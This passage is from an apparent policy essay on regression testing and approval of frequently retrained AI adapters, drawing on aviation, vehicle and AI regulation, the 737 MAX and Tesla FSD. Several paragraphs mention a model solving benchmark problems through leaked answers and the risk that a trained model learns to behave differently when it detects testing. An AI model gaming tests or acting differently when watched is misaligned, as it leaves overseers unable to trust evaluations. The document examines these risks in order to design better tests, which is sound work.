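Running both versions on the same requests can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. In the best case for the test, the new adapter repeats all the old mistakes and adds some of its own, so every changed decision is a change for the worse. Five such changes and none for the better would be convincing, since the chance of that would be 1 in 32 if both directions were equally likely. About 670 requests would then give the same 80% chance of detection. In practice, some decisions also change at random when the company retrains, so the number needed is between 670 and 1,800, or higher if the versions vary a lot.

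These figures are for one behaviour, but any behaviour may have changed. If the company checks 40 behaviours, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm every week (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). People soon ignore alarms that are false so often. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the company has to cut the chance of a false alarm for each behaviour to about 0.125%. This raises the number of requests per version from 1,800 to 4,400 for each behaviour, or 176,000 for all 40. An aircraft developer avoids most of this work by showing that 35 of the 40 behaviours could not have changed.

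### What gets through in a year

No test catches everything, so the risk depends on the number of updates as well as the quality of each test. Suppose 10% of updates contain a serious fault and the tests miss 5% of those faults. The chance that a given update passes with a serious fault is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Over *k* updates, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995ᵏ.

| Updates | Number a year | Chance that at least one fault gets through |
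|---|---|---|
| Every 13 weeks | 4 | 2% |
| Weekly | 52 | 23% |
| Daily | 365 | 84% |
| Every five hours, roughly as Cursor retrains Composer | 1,752 | More than 99.9% |

To get the daily figure down to the weekly one, the company would have to miss only 0.7% of faults instead of 5%.

The table assumes that a small update is as likely to contain a fault as a large one, which biases the comparison against frequent updates. A daily adapter learns from about 700 corrections instead of 5,000. If the chance of a fault falls in proportion, to about 1.4% per update, the yearly figure for daily updates drops back to 23%. The true figure is probably between 23% and the one in the table, because only some faults come from bad corrections, which arrive at the same rate however often the adapter is updated. Others come from the retraining itself, such as when a job loads the wrong settings.

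The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent. If the company has no tests for gift cards, it will miss every gift-card fault, so its misses will come in clusters. The number of updates then makes little difference, and the company needs to add tests for gift cards.

### How the tests themselves wear out

An aircraft developer can run the same regression test for 20 years because the software can't learn the answers. An AI model can, so a company that retrains one every week has to assume that its tests will gradually become less useful.

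Reusing the same test requests causes part of the problem, even if none of them enters the training data. Suppose the company trains 20 candidate adapters, tests each on the same 2,000 requests and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all 20 really fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, the released one will appear, by luck, to fail only about 0.6% of the time. The same thing happens more slowly when engineers adjust the training settings every week until the results on the same test look good.

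The usual remedy is to choose the adapter using one set of requests and measure it on another that nobody has used before. The company should still keep its old tests to check whether old faults have returned, but it should rely on the results from fresh requests. If a person needs a minute to label each request, labelling 1,800 a week takes 30 hours.

Test cases can also leak into the training data. The refund company is especially at risk because its corrections and its saved requests come from the same customers. If a fifth of the test requests are in the training data and the adapter gets those right, a true error rate of 2% will be measured as 1.6%.

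Large developers can also misreport what their models were trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The company had said that it trained only on the public training puzzles, but it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The reported scores were still meaningful because they came from a separate, semi-private set that it hadn't trained on. This is a good reason to keep some tests where the training team can't access them.

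Leaks can also happen during the test. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, where it may come across the test's answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 more cases in which the model had solved a problem in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, so leaks are sometimes a minor problem, but Anthropic had to look for them to find that out.

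A harder problem arises when a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted. Engineers wrote that code deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it. A trained model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of code to find. The models in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments behaved well on the standard questions and badly elsewhere, which had much the same effect, although they were not detecting tests.

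The refund company can make its tests hard to recognise by replaying real requests with the same system prompt and tools as in live use. The refund tool has to be a fake so that no money goes out, but it should respond as slowly and fail as often as the real one. The dates also need to be plausible, since a complaint in June about a parcel from last March would reveal the test.

The company can also use the technique from the fishing trip example. If many of this week's corrections concern garden furniture, it should take some of its ordinary test requests, about late parcels or duplicate payments, and change the product to a garden chair. The right decision stays the same, so a program can grade the results. If the assistant starts giving refunds for late garden chairs but not for late lamps, the company has found a fault that its usual tests would have missed.

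## Deciding who has to approve the change

Even if this week's adapter passes all its tests, someone has to decide whether the refund company may release it on its own authority or needs outside approval first. Aviation and vehicle authorities don't have the staff to examine every change, so they sort changes by how much could go wrong. The manufacturer usually sorts them first, and it has an obvious incentive to call a change small.

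### Aircraft: minor changes and major changes

Section 21.93 of the US aviation regulations defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Apart from some special rules on noise and emissions, every other change is major, so a company that can't justify calling a change minor has to treat it as major.

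The company can approve a minor change before sending the FAA any data, if it uses a method the FAA has accepted. For a major change, it must first show the FAA that the changed design complies.

The FAA's withdrawn order on software approval, which contained the ten impact analyses, let a company verify and document a minor change itself and then install it without further oversight. The company still had to submit a description and a justification. It could also write its own procedure for sorting changes, which the FAA expected to review and approve.

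The order's examples of minor changes to older systems included a new format for maintenance information and a new gain (a multiplier in a control program) within the range that the original tests covered. If the FAA approved an autopilot after tests with gains from 0.8 to 1.2, a change from 1.0 to 1.1 could be minor, but a change to 1.3 could not. The FAA did not want companies to use this route if the system had caused trouble in service or now did a different job.

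The vertical-speed filter would almost certainly be a major change, because it delays an alert.

### Which year's rules apply

An aircraft design can stay in production for 50 years, and the safety requirements change in the meantime. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines whether a changed design has to meet the newer requirements.

By default, the change and everything it affects must meet the requirements in force when the company applies. But the company may use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", or that the newer requirements would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant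 earlier changes, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a big redesign into small steps.

AI developers would face the same issue. Suppose an authority had approved the refund assistant in 2024, before researchers discovered that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Under a rule like 21.101, a routine update in 2026 might not have to pass any tests for this problem. That seems too lenient for a field in which the known ways to fail change every year. But if every new test applied to every weekly update, the company could never be sure which tests it had to pass.

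### Cars: three questions about the old approval

Under Regulation 156, a carmaker must assess whether an update adds or changes functions compared with the car that the authority approved. It has to consider whether:

- entries in the information package, the technical description behind the approval, will need to change
- the test results no longer cover the vehicle after the update
- any change to the car's functions will affect its type approval

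The answer to all three questions is no for the repair to the steering unit's fault log, so the carmaker can release it. The new lane-keeping behaviour gets at least one yes, because the old test drives measured how the old software steered. The carmaker therefore has to go back to the authority, which extended the approval in Zastrow's steering example.

The point about test results would cause the most trouble for a trained model. If the information package describes a neural network that uses the front camera to steer, that description will still be true after the carmaker retrains the network, but the old test results may no longer be accurate.

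For every update, the carmaker also has to record the update's purpose and whether it asked for an approval, and confirm that the update passed verification. So even when the carmaker decides that no approval is necessary, there is a record that an auditor can check. In the Netherlands, the auditor is either the national vehicle authority (RDW) or a technical service that RDW has designated, according to RDW's *Software updates*.

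### How RDW handled changes to Tesla's driver assistance

In April 2026, RDW became the first authority in the EU to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, including over 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. The approval doesn't cover Tesla's American software, which RDW has stressed is a different version and not directly comparable.

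The approval was provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could recognise it. Finland did so on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. The European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

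Drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, or 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed this feature, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. Germany offered its support if Tesla lowered the maximum to 10% and changed the system's name.

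On 3 November, RDW approved a set of changes that Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The most important change cut FSD's maximum speed margin from 50% to 10%. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would not harm how the system or the car worked and would have no unexpected effects, so the existing approval still applied and needed no amendment. RDW informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the system.

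This seems right, because a car that can do 110 on such a road stays within what RDW had already approved, much like an autopilot gain that stays inside the tested band. The approval document records whether the car still complies. A change can matter enough to decide Germany's vote without affecting compliance, and so without altering the document.

RDW approved more restrictions on 16 November. Drivers must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*). In both cases, anyone could see how the new version differed from the approved one. A retrained driving network would be a much harder case, because the car could drive differently even if all the settings stayed the same.

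### The United States and China

In the United States, a carmaker can release an update without outside approval if it believes the update meets safety standards. In 2018, Consumer Reports found that Tesla's Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla changed the brake software wirelessly, and within days the car stopped in 133 feet. Under Regulation 156, Tesla would have had to check whether the old brake tests still covered the car, and they probably would not have.

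US carmakers have to report updates that repair safety defects. In 2021, while NHTSA was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect emergency lights, but did not file a recall notice. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file one if its update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk, even if no car has to visit a garage. Because this requirement covers only updates that fix known defects, an update that introduces a new defect gets no official attention until something goes wrong.

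China has stricter rules on wireless updates, which its industry ministry and market regulator tightened in February 2025. A carmaker has to file an update with the ministry before releasing it, and also has to update the product approval if the update changes the car's approved technical parameters. Automated driving at level 3 or above, where the driver may stop watching the road in some conditions, needs the ministry's permission. An update that repairs a defect counts as a recall and goes to the market regulator. Filing gives the authorities a record of every update and a chance to object without having to test each one.

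### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known failure to reclassify a change happened while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, rather than in an update to aircraft in service. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. It approved the MAX in March 2017 by amending the same type certificate, which under the changed product rule allowed parts of the aircraft to meet older requirements instead of current ones. The MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose pointed well above the oncoming airflow, the engine housings produced extra lift that pushed it up further. The pilot's control column then felt too light when regulations require it to feel heavier.

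Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. This first version acted only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

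In early 2016, test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to correct it. A slow aircraft needs a larger stabilizer movement to get the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old one. An aircraft can also stall at low speed without high g-force, so Boeing dropped that condition. From then on, one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off MCAS in ordinary flight.

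MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. The stabiliser had a little under 5 degrees of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected activations would take it roughly to its limit. At 0.6 degrees per activation, reaching the limit would have taken about eight.

Boeing had rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades of severity below catastrophic. This use of "major" is unrelated to the term "major change". The rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. It also rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within a few seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

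The analysis also left out the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested unintended stabiliser movement in the simulator without those alarms. The Lion Air pilots had a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. Boeing had also not adequately rechecked its assumptions or identified the effect on pilots' workload. It never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The panel believed that the FAA's specialists would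 probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details.

The 737 MAX as a whole was a major change, and the FAA spent years on it. Within that project, Boeing mistakenly treated the 2016 expansion of MCAS as an adjustment to something it had already analysed, although nobody formally classified MCAS as a minor change. Better classification could have led someone to ask whether one sensor was still enough, but it would not have removed every cause of the crashes. Lion Air's aircraft, for example, had a badly calibrated sensor.

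Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences from older 737s small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the expansion of MCAS. Airline pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

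Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later design changes that materially alter what they submitted. Knowingly withholding this information carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The Act limits what the FAA can delegate to a manufacturer's staff before the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. It also required the FAA to start revising the changed product rule so that changes are evaluated in the context of the whole aircraft, as the panel had recommended.

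The refund company could make Boeing's mistake without retraining anything. Suppose customers complain about delays, so the company raises the refund limit from $50 to $200 and stops requiring an order lookup. The adapter still passes all its old tests, but when the company decided how many tests were enough, it assumed that a wrong refund would cost at most $50 and would be for a real order.

### How small changes add up

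An assistant that learns every week can change as much through a series of small updates as MCAS did in one large one, and each update may look harmless.

Suppose the assistant decides 95% of requests correctly when the company first approves it. Small differences between versions are often noise, so the company accepts any new adapter that is at most 1 percentage point worse than last week's. If every adapter is a full point worse, the assistant loses 26 points in half a year without breaking the rule. A better rule would allow a drop of at most 2 points from the version the company originally approved.

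| Week | Correct decisions | At most 1 point below last week? | At most 2 points below the approved version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | | |
| 1 | 94% | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 93% | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 92% | Accept | Reject |
| 26 | 69% | Accept | Reject |

A loss of a full point every week is the worst case, and random errors would partly cancel out. But the errors may well be mostly in one direction, because customers complain far more about refusals than about refunds they shouldn't have received. The corrections could therefore make the assistant slightly more generous every week.

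A fixed baseline also makes the loss easier to detect. At the same false-alarm and miss rates as in the earlier comparison, the company needs about 6,400 requests per version to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 6%, but only about 830 to detect a rise from 5% to 8%. A company that runs 1,000 requests per version would often miss each one-point weekly rise, but it would probably detect the three-point total by the third week.

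The baseline gets old. When the returns policy changes from 30 days to 60, the approved adapter will make mistakes under the new policy, and almost any new adapter will look good beside it. The company should also set a minimum that doesn't depend on any earlier version, such as 93% correct under the current policy. The minimum also limits gradual decline. Without one, a company that approves a new baseline every quarter and allows a loss of 2 points each time can lose 8 points a year.

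Under Regulation 156, the carmaker compares the updated car with a fixed baseline, which is the information package and test results that the approval was based on. Section 21.101 has a similar effect because it requires the FAA to consider all the relevant earlier changes together.

### Which AI updates trigger a new review

In AI law, the closest counterpart to a major change is a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new assessment.

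Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides whether a modification is substantial. If it is, the system needs a new assessment, which the provider also carries out for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Outside bodies carry out the assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. National authorities can intervene later. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own legislation.

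These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

General-purpose models have separate rules. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Suppose the refund company's main model was trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and each of the 5,000 weekly corrections has 500. A week's retraining covers 2.5 million tokens, or about one four-millionth of the original training, so the company would take some 25,000 years to reach the threshold. The threshold is a sensible way to exempt small companies,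 but computing power is no better than a count of changed lines of code as a measure of how much behaviour has changed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, is voluntary and goes into more detail for the most powerful ones. A developer that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if a change such as further training or access to new tools materially undermines that justification. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

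California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description.

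The developers' own frameworks have used various triggers:

- Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of capability expressed as training effort, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. A rewrite in 2026 moved to regular risk reports.
- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models. It also covers changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they mean that the earlier report no longer reasonably applies.
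- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 provides for further assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

Anthropic's fourfold trigger counted from the last model that had gone through a full assessment, which was useful because small updates can add up. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, three updates would give a factor of 3.4 and a fourth would bring it to 5.1, triggering an assessment. If the company had compared each model only with the one before, no number of such updates would have triggered one.

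Under these frameworks, developers mostly check whether a model has become more capable, because they worry about dangers such as help with weapons. An update that made a model more dishonest without making it more capable could easily fail to trigger a new assessment.

### The refund assistant under each rule

The table applies the AI rules to the assistant as written. It applies the aircraft and vehicle rules as if they covered the assistant, treating a wrong refund as a danger to safety.

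| Rule | Who classifies the update | What leads to a closer review | This week's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 21.93, US aircraft | The company, by a method the FAA accepts | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness | Major, because any refund decision may have changed |
| Section 21.101, US aircraft | The FAA | A significant change, such as one that invalidates earlier assumptions | Not significant while the assistant's job and limits stay the same |
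| Regulation 156 | The carmaker, by an audited process | A yes to any of the three questions | Back to the authority, because the old test results no longer cover it |
| US rules for cars | The carmaker | A safety defect | Release it, and report any defect found later |
| China's rules for cars | The carmaker, which files the update with the ministry | Changed approved parameters, or automated driving at level 3 or above | File it before release, and probably ask permission, since the assistant pays refunds unsupervised |
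| EU AI Act | The provider | Substantial modification of a high-risk system | No new assessment, because refunds are not a high-risk use |
| EU code of practice | The developer that signed it | A materially undermined justification | None, because the company does not develop a model of that kind |
| SB 53 | The developer | A new or substantially modified frontier model | None, because the retraining is far too small |
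| Developers' frameworks | The developer | Mostly greater capability | None for the company |

The strictest vehicle and aviation rules would require the company to go to an authority 52 times a year. The AI rules would never require this, because they concern either listed high-risk uses or catastrophic harm. Neither result is very satisfactory. The company is still liable for what the assistant tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. But with liability, as with the American rules for cars, the official check comes after the harm is done.

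If the company instead let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, based on their creditworthiness, it would be using AI for one of the Act's high-risk purposes. It would then need a conformity assessment, even if it hadn't changed the model's weights.

### Should the developer or an outsider decide?

The developer knows the system best and can decide quickly, while authorities have limited capacity. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for complete vehicles and components, or around 200 per working day, and could not also study every software repair. If an authority must approve even trivial changes, companies will put off useful ones, and people will keep using software with known faults.

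Developers have an incentive to classify changes too leniently, because a strict classification means expense or delay for them, while the harm from a lax one falls on other people. Boeing stood to lose $1 million per aircraft on its Southwest order if the FAA found the MAX too different from older 737s. The refund company's incentive is weaker, but its engineers would like to release on Friday.

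Outside approval helps only if the approver has good evidence. In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval. RDW replied that it had run its own tests and checked how Tesla collected its data, and that its own experts had reviewed the statistical analysis. That is much more than the FAA did for MCAS. But manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval, so RDW can't publish everything, and outsiders can't fully check its answer.

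RDW also pointed out that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the system in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. This is reassuring about common faults but weak evidence about deaths. At the average US rate of one death per 74 million miles, a fleet would have an 82% chance of driving that far without a death. RDW's decision to require reports from Tesla every month instead of every year is probably more useful, because it gives RDW a chance to reconsider its approval.

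A workable compromise is to let the developer classify its own updates under criteria that an outsider has approved, and have the outsider check a random sample. The sample has to be fairly large. If the company wrongly labels 5 of a year's 52 weekly updates as minor and an auditor checks 5 at random, the auditor has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. With 13 checks, the chance rises to 78%. The auditor should also check every update that changes a limit, a tool or the assistant's job, since these updates are few and most resemble the expansion of MCAS.

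For a system that issues refunds of up to $50, the outside approver doesn't have to be a government authority. The company's finance department could do it, provided that it keeps the approved baseline, sets the minimum score and can stop a release. The engineers who train the adapter shouldn't be able to change the baseline or the minimum score, or override a decision to stop a release. A system that could injure someone needs an approver whose salary doesn't depend on the release.

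## Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving 52 adapters a year is a lot of work, even for a finance department in the same building. It could instead approve a range of changes once and let the engineers release any adapter that stays within it. Aviation has long done this with settings and data files. NASA has also flown a neural network that learned during flight, but nobody has certified that kind of system for airliners.

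### Software that the airline may change itself

User-modifiable software is aircraft software that the operator may change within approved limits without asking the authority again. The FAA explained the arrangement in chapter 7 of its old order on software approval. The manufacturer divides the system into a part that may change and a part that may not. The authority approves the whole system once, along with the limits, procedures and tools for making changes. After that, the airline is responsible for testing its changes and tracking versions.

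The FAA removed Chapter 7 in 2018, along with the rest of the order's detailed guidance. Its current circular on DO-178C still covers user-modifiable software, though only briefly, and mostly refers developers to section 2.5.2 of the standard.

The permission is narrow. Under the old order, the software lost its user-modifiable status, and needed design approval, if a change affected any of these:

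- safety margins
- what the aircraft can do in operation
- the crew's workload
- the parts of the software that the airline may not change
- the protection mechanisms, or the boundaries between parts
- the pre-approved range of data, parameters or equipment performance

The FAA also excluded changes to figures that pilots use to work out the aircraft's performance, even if the display presents them only as advice. So an airline may not reduce the safety margin, even slightly. On a strict reading, the refund assistant's adapter would never qualify, because retraining it is meant to change decisions about money.

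The rules on protection are more useful for AI. A protection mechanism stops the modifiable part from interfering with everything else. If the mechanism is software, the FAA wanted it built to the highest software level in the system. A list of messages might be level E, but if it shares a computer with a level B function, the mechanism separating them has to be level B. No change or failure in the modifiable part may disable the mechanism, and nobody should be able to breach it by accident or on purpose. It also can't depend on anything the user does. For example, the program itself has to reject values above 200, because a manual telling airline staff not to enter them doesn't count as protection.

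A line in the assistant's system prompt that forbids refunds above $50 fails this test, because it works only if the model follows it, and retraining changes the model. The separate refund program can pass. Suppose it pays only when four conditions hold: the amount is at most $50, the order lookup is complete, the order has had no earlier refund, and the payment keeps the day's total within a cap. MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, would take five tests, and the company can easily test all 16 combinations.

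It should also test what happens when two requests arrive at once. If $60 remains under the daily cap and the program checks two $50 refunds against the total before recording either, it will pay both.

The FAA also wanted to approve the tools used to make changes, including how the manufacturer would control their versions and use. An airline that altered an approved tool or the protected software violated the type design, and the aircraft could lose its type certificate. The refund company's equivalent tool is its training program. If an engineer doubles the size of each training step, last month's evidence about how much a weekly update tends to change the assistant no longer applies.

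### Why testing each setting is not enough

Some equipment has several trims, which are small adjustments to how it works. The FAA warned that if trims could affect safety, testing each one separately across its range is generally not acceptable, because some combinations may still be unsafe. There are usually too many combinations to check them all, so the FAA generally accepts only specific combinations that have been verified together.

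The descent alert from the aircraft display shows how two acceptable settings can combine badly. Suppose the aircraft suddenly starts descending at 4,000 feet per minute, and the alert must sound within four seconds. The delay is the averaging time multiplied by the alert threshold and divided by 4,000. (An alert would not qualify as user-modifiable, but the arithmetic is the same for settings that do.)

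| Averaging time | Alert threshold | Delay | Within four seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,000 feet per minute | 0.75 seconds | Yes |
| 5 seconds | 3,000 feet per minute | 3.75 seconds | Yes |
| 1 second | 3,800 feet per minute | 0.95 seconds | Yes |
| 5 seconds | 3,800 feet per minute | 4.75 seconds | No |

An engineer who changed one setting at a time would see only the first three rows.

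With ten settings of ten values each, testing changes to one setting at a time from a baseline takes 91 tests. Testing every combination takes 10 billion, or about 317 years at one test per second. The refund assistant's adapter has 20 million weights, and each two-byte weight can take 65,536 values. The number of possible adapters therefore has about 96 million digits, while 10 billion has 11.

That comparison makes the adapter look somewhat harder to check than it is, because the company only has to check the versions it releases. An adapter that has passed the tests is a verified set of 20 million values. But the company can't approve next week's adapter just because each of its weights lies within the range that earlier adapters covered.

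Limiting how far each weight can move can work when a model has very few weights. The three-weight model started with 0.2 for a late parcel, 0.5 for an angry customer and 0.3 for a damaged item, and paid a refund when the score reached 0.9. Suppose training may move each weight by at most 0.03. A request from an angry customer with a damaged item scores 0.8 and can rise only to 0.86, while a request with all three features scores 1.0 and can't fall below 0.91. Every other request is further from the threshold, so checking these two is enough to show that no allowed change to the weights can alter a decision.

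A model whose decisions can't change also can't learn anything useful. If the limit is 0.06 instead, the model's decisions could change on those two kinds of request but no others, so the company would know exactly what to test.

The method does not work with 20 million weights. If they all contributed to one score in this simple way, each could move by at most five billionths without risking a total shift above 0.1. A real adapter is also more complicated than a sum, and a proof would have to account for its effects through the whole frozen main model.

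### Calibration tables and navigation data

DO-178C's parameter data items, the settings files stored separately from a program's code, are closer to an adapter in one respect, since their values can affect safety. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1000 Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a paper from a user group of the bodies behind the standard, explains how a manufacturer can fill in such a file after the authority has approved the software.

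One of its examples is an engine computer with level A software and a pressure sensor whose errors can make the engine flame out. The factory calibrates each sensor and loads a correction table for it, so there could be thousands of different tables. The certification covers the size of the table and the range of values it may contain, and the developer tests whether the software handles them correctly. The manufacturer then needs an approved process for filling in and checking each table.

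DO-178C has two objectives for these files: the file must be correct and complete, and the checks must have covered all of it. Only the first applies at level D. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (2024) has discussed the difference between the two. "Correct" has a plain meaning for a calibration table, because the factory can compare every entry with a reference instrument. The weights in an adapter can't be checked this way, because no instrument can supply the right value for any of them.

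Range checks are not enough even for ordinary data. The forum's paper also describes rigging data, which an aircraft manufacturer calculates separately for each aircraft's flight controls. The software typically rejects impossible values, but a wrong value within the valid range can still be dangerous. The manufacturer therefore has to verify every file and can't classify the data as user-modifiable. The $50 limit has the same weakness, since it would allow a $30 refund to someone who isn't owed one.

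If a tool fills in the file and nobody verifies the result, the tool must meet DO-178C's strictest criterion for tools. A company that stopped testing its weekly adapters would similarly be relying entirely on its training program.

Aeronautical databases, which hold navigation data, terrain, obstacles and airport maps, change on a fixed schedule. A new edition of the navigation data comes out every 28 days. According to chapter 15 of the FAA's old order, a supplier can receive a letter of acceptance by showing that its process meets DO-200A, a standard for handling aeronautical data (replaced by DO-200B in 2015). The letter covers the process, so the FAA doesn't have to examine each edition. Checks at loading should catch a damaged file or one that doesn't match the aircraft's equipment.

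This works because the supplier's main job is to deliver facts to the cockpit without corrupting them. Someone can check the runway length in the database against the actual runway, and the program that reads the number stays the same. Other databases can switch functions on or change the path a program takes. The FAA treated those as part of the aircraft's design and wanted a software level for each.

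The refund company could treat its returns policy as the simpler kind of data. The assistant now reads the policy as a document, so it may misread even a correct edit from 30 days to 60 and make wrong decisions. If the refund program instead took the number of days from a small table and calculated the deadline itself, anyone could check the entry against the published policy.

### NASA's learning F-15

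People or instruments supply the values in those files. In adaptive flight control, the aircraft adjusts its own settings in flight, for example to stay controllable after damage. NASA tried this on a heavily modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B.

The early flights used a network that engineers trained beforehand on the F-15's aerodynamic data. FlightGlobal reported 15 flights at altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. In 2006, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, NASA let a network learn in real time while the control system simulated failures.

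Slides by Bosworth, a NASA engineer, give the rule by which the network adjusted a weight *W*. In slightly simplified notation, it is

rate of change of *W* = −*G* × (*E* × *B* + *L* × |*E*| × *W*)

*E* is the error signal, the difference between the aircraft's response and the desired one. *B* is the network input for the weight, *G* sets the speed of learning, and *L* sets how strongly the rule pulls the weight back towards zero. When the error is zero, the weight doesn't change. Once *W* is larger than *B*/*L* (ignoring signs), the pull towards zero is stronger than any push from the error, however large the error is. For instance, if *B* never exceeds 1 and *L* is 0.5, a weight that starts at zero can't grow beyond 2.

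NASA also set explicit limits on the weights and added dead zones, which ignore very small errors so that the network doesn't learn from noise. According to Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, the network ran on a separate research computer, while the limits and safety monitors ran on the flight-critical one. The FAA required the same separation for user-modifiable software.

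NASA tested two main failures. In the first, the control system made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that the aircraft behaved better with adaptation than without, but that the network kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. The second failure froze one stabilator, a movable tail surface. Adaptation brought little or no improvement, and the aircraft was prone to oscillations in which the pilot's corrections made the next swing worse. A redesigned controller did significantly better in later flights.

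So the limits kept the learning within bounds, but they couldn't ensure that it helped. That was acceptable for a research flight in a restricted range of conditions, but certification to carry passengers requires evidence that the system does its job.

### What blocked certification

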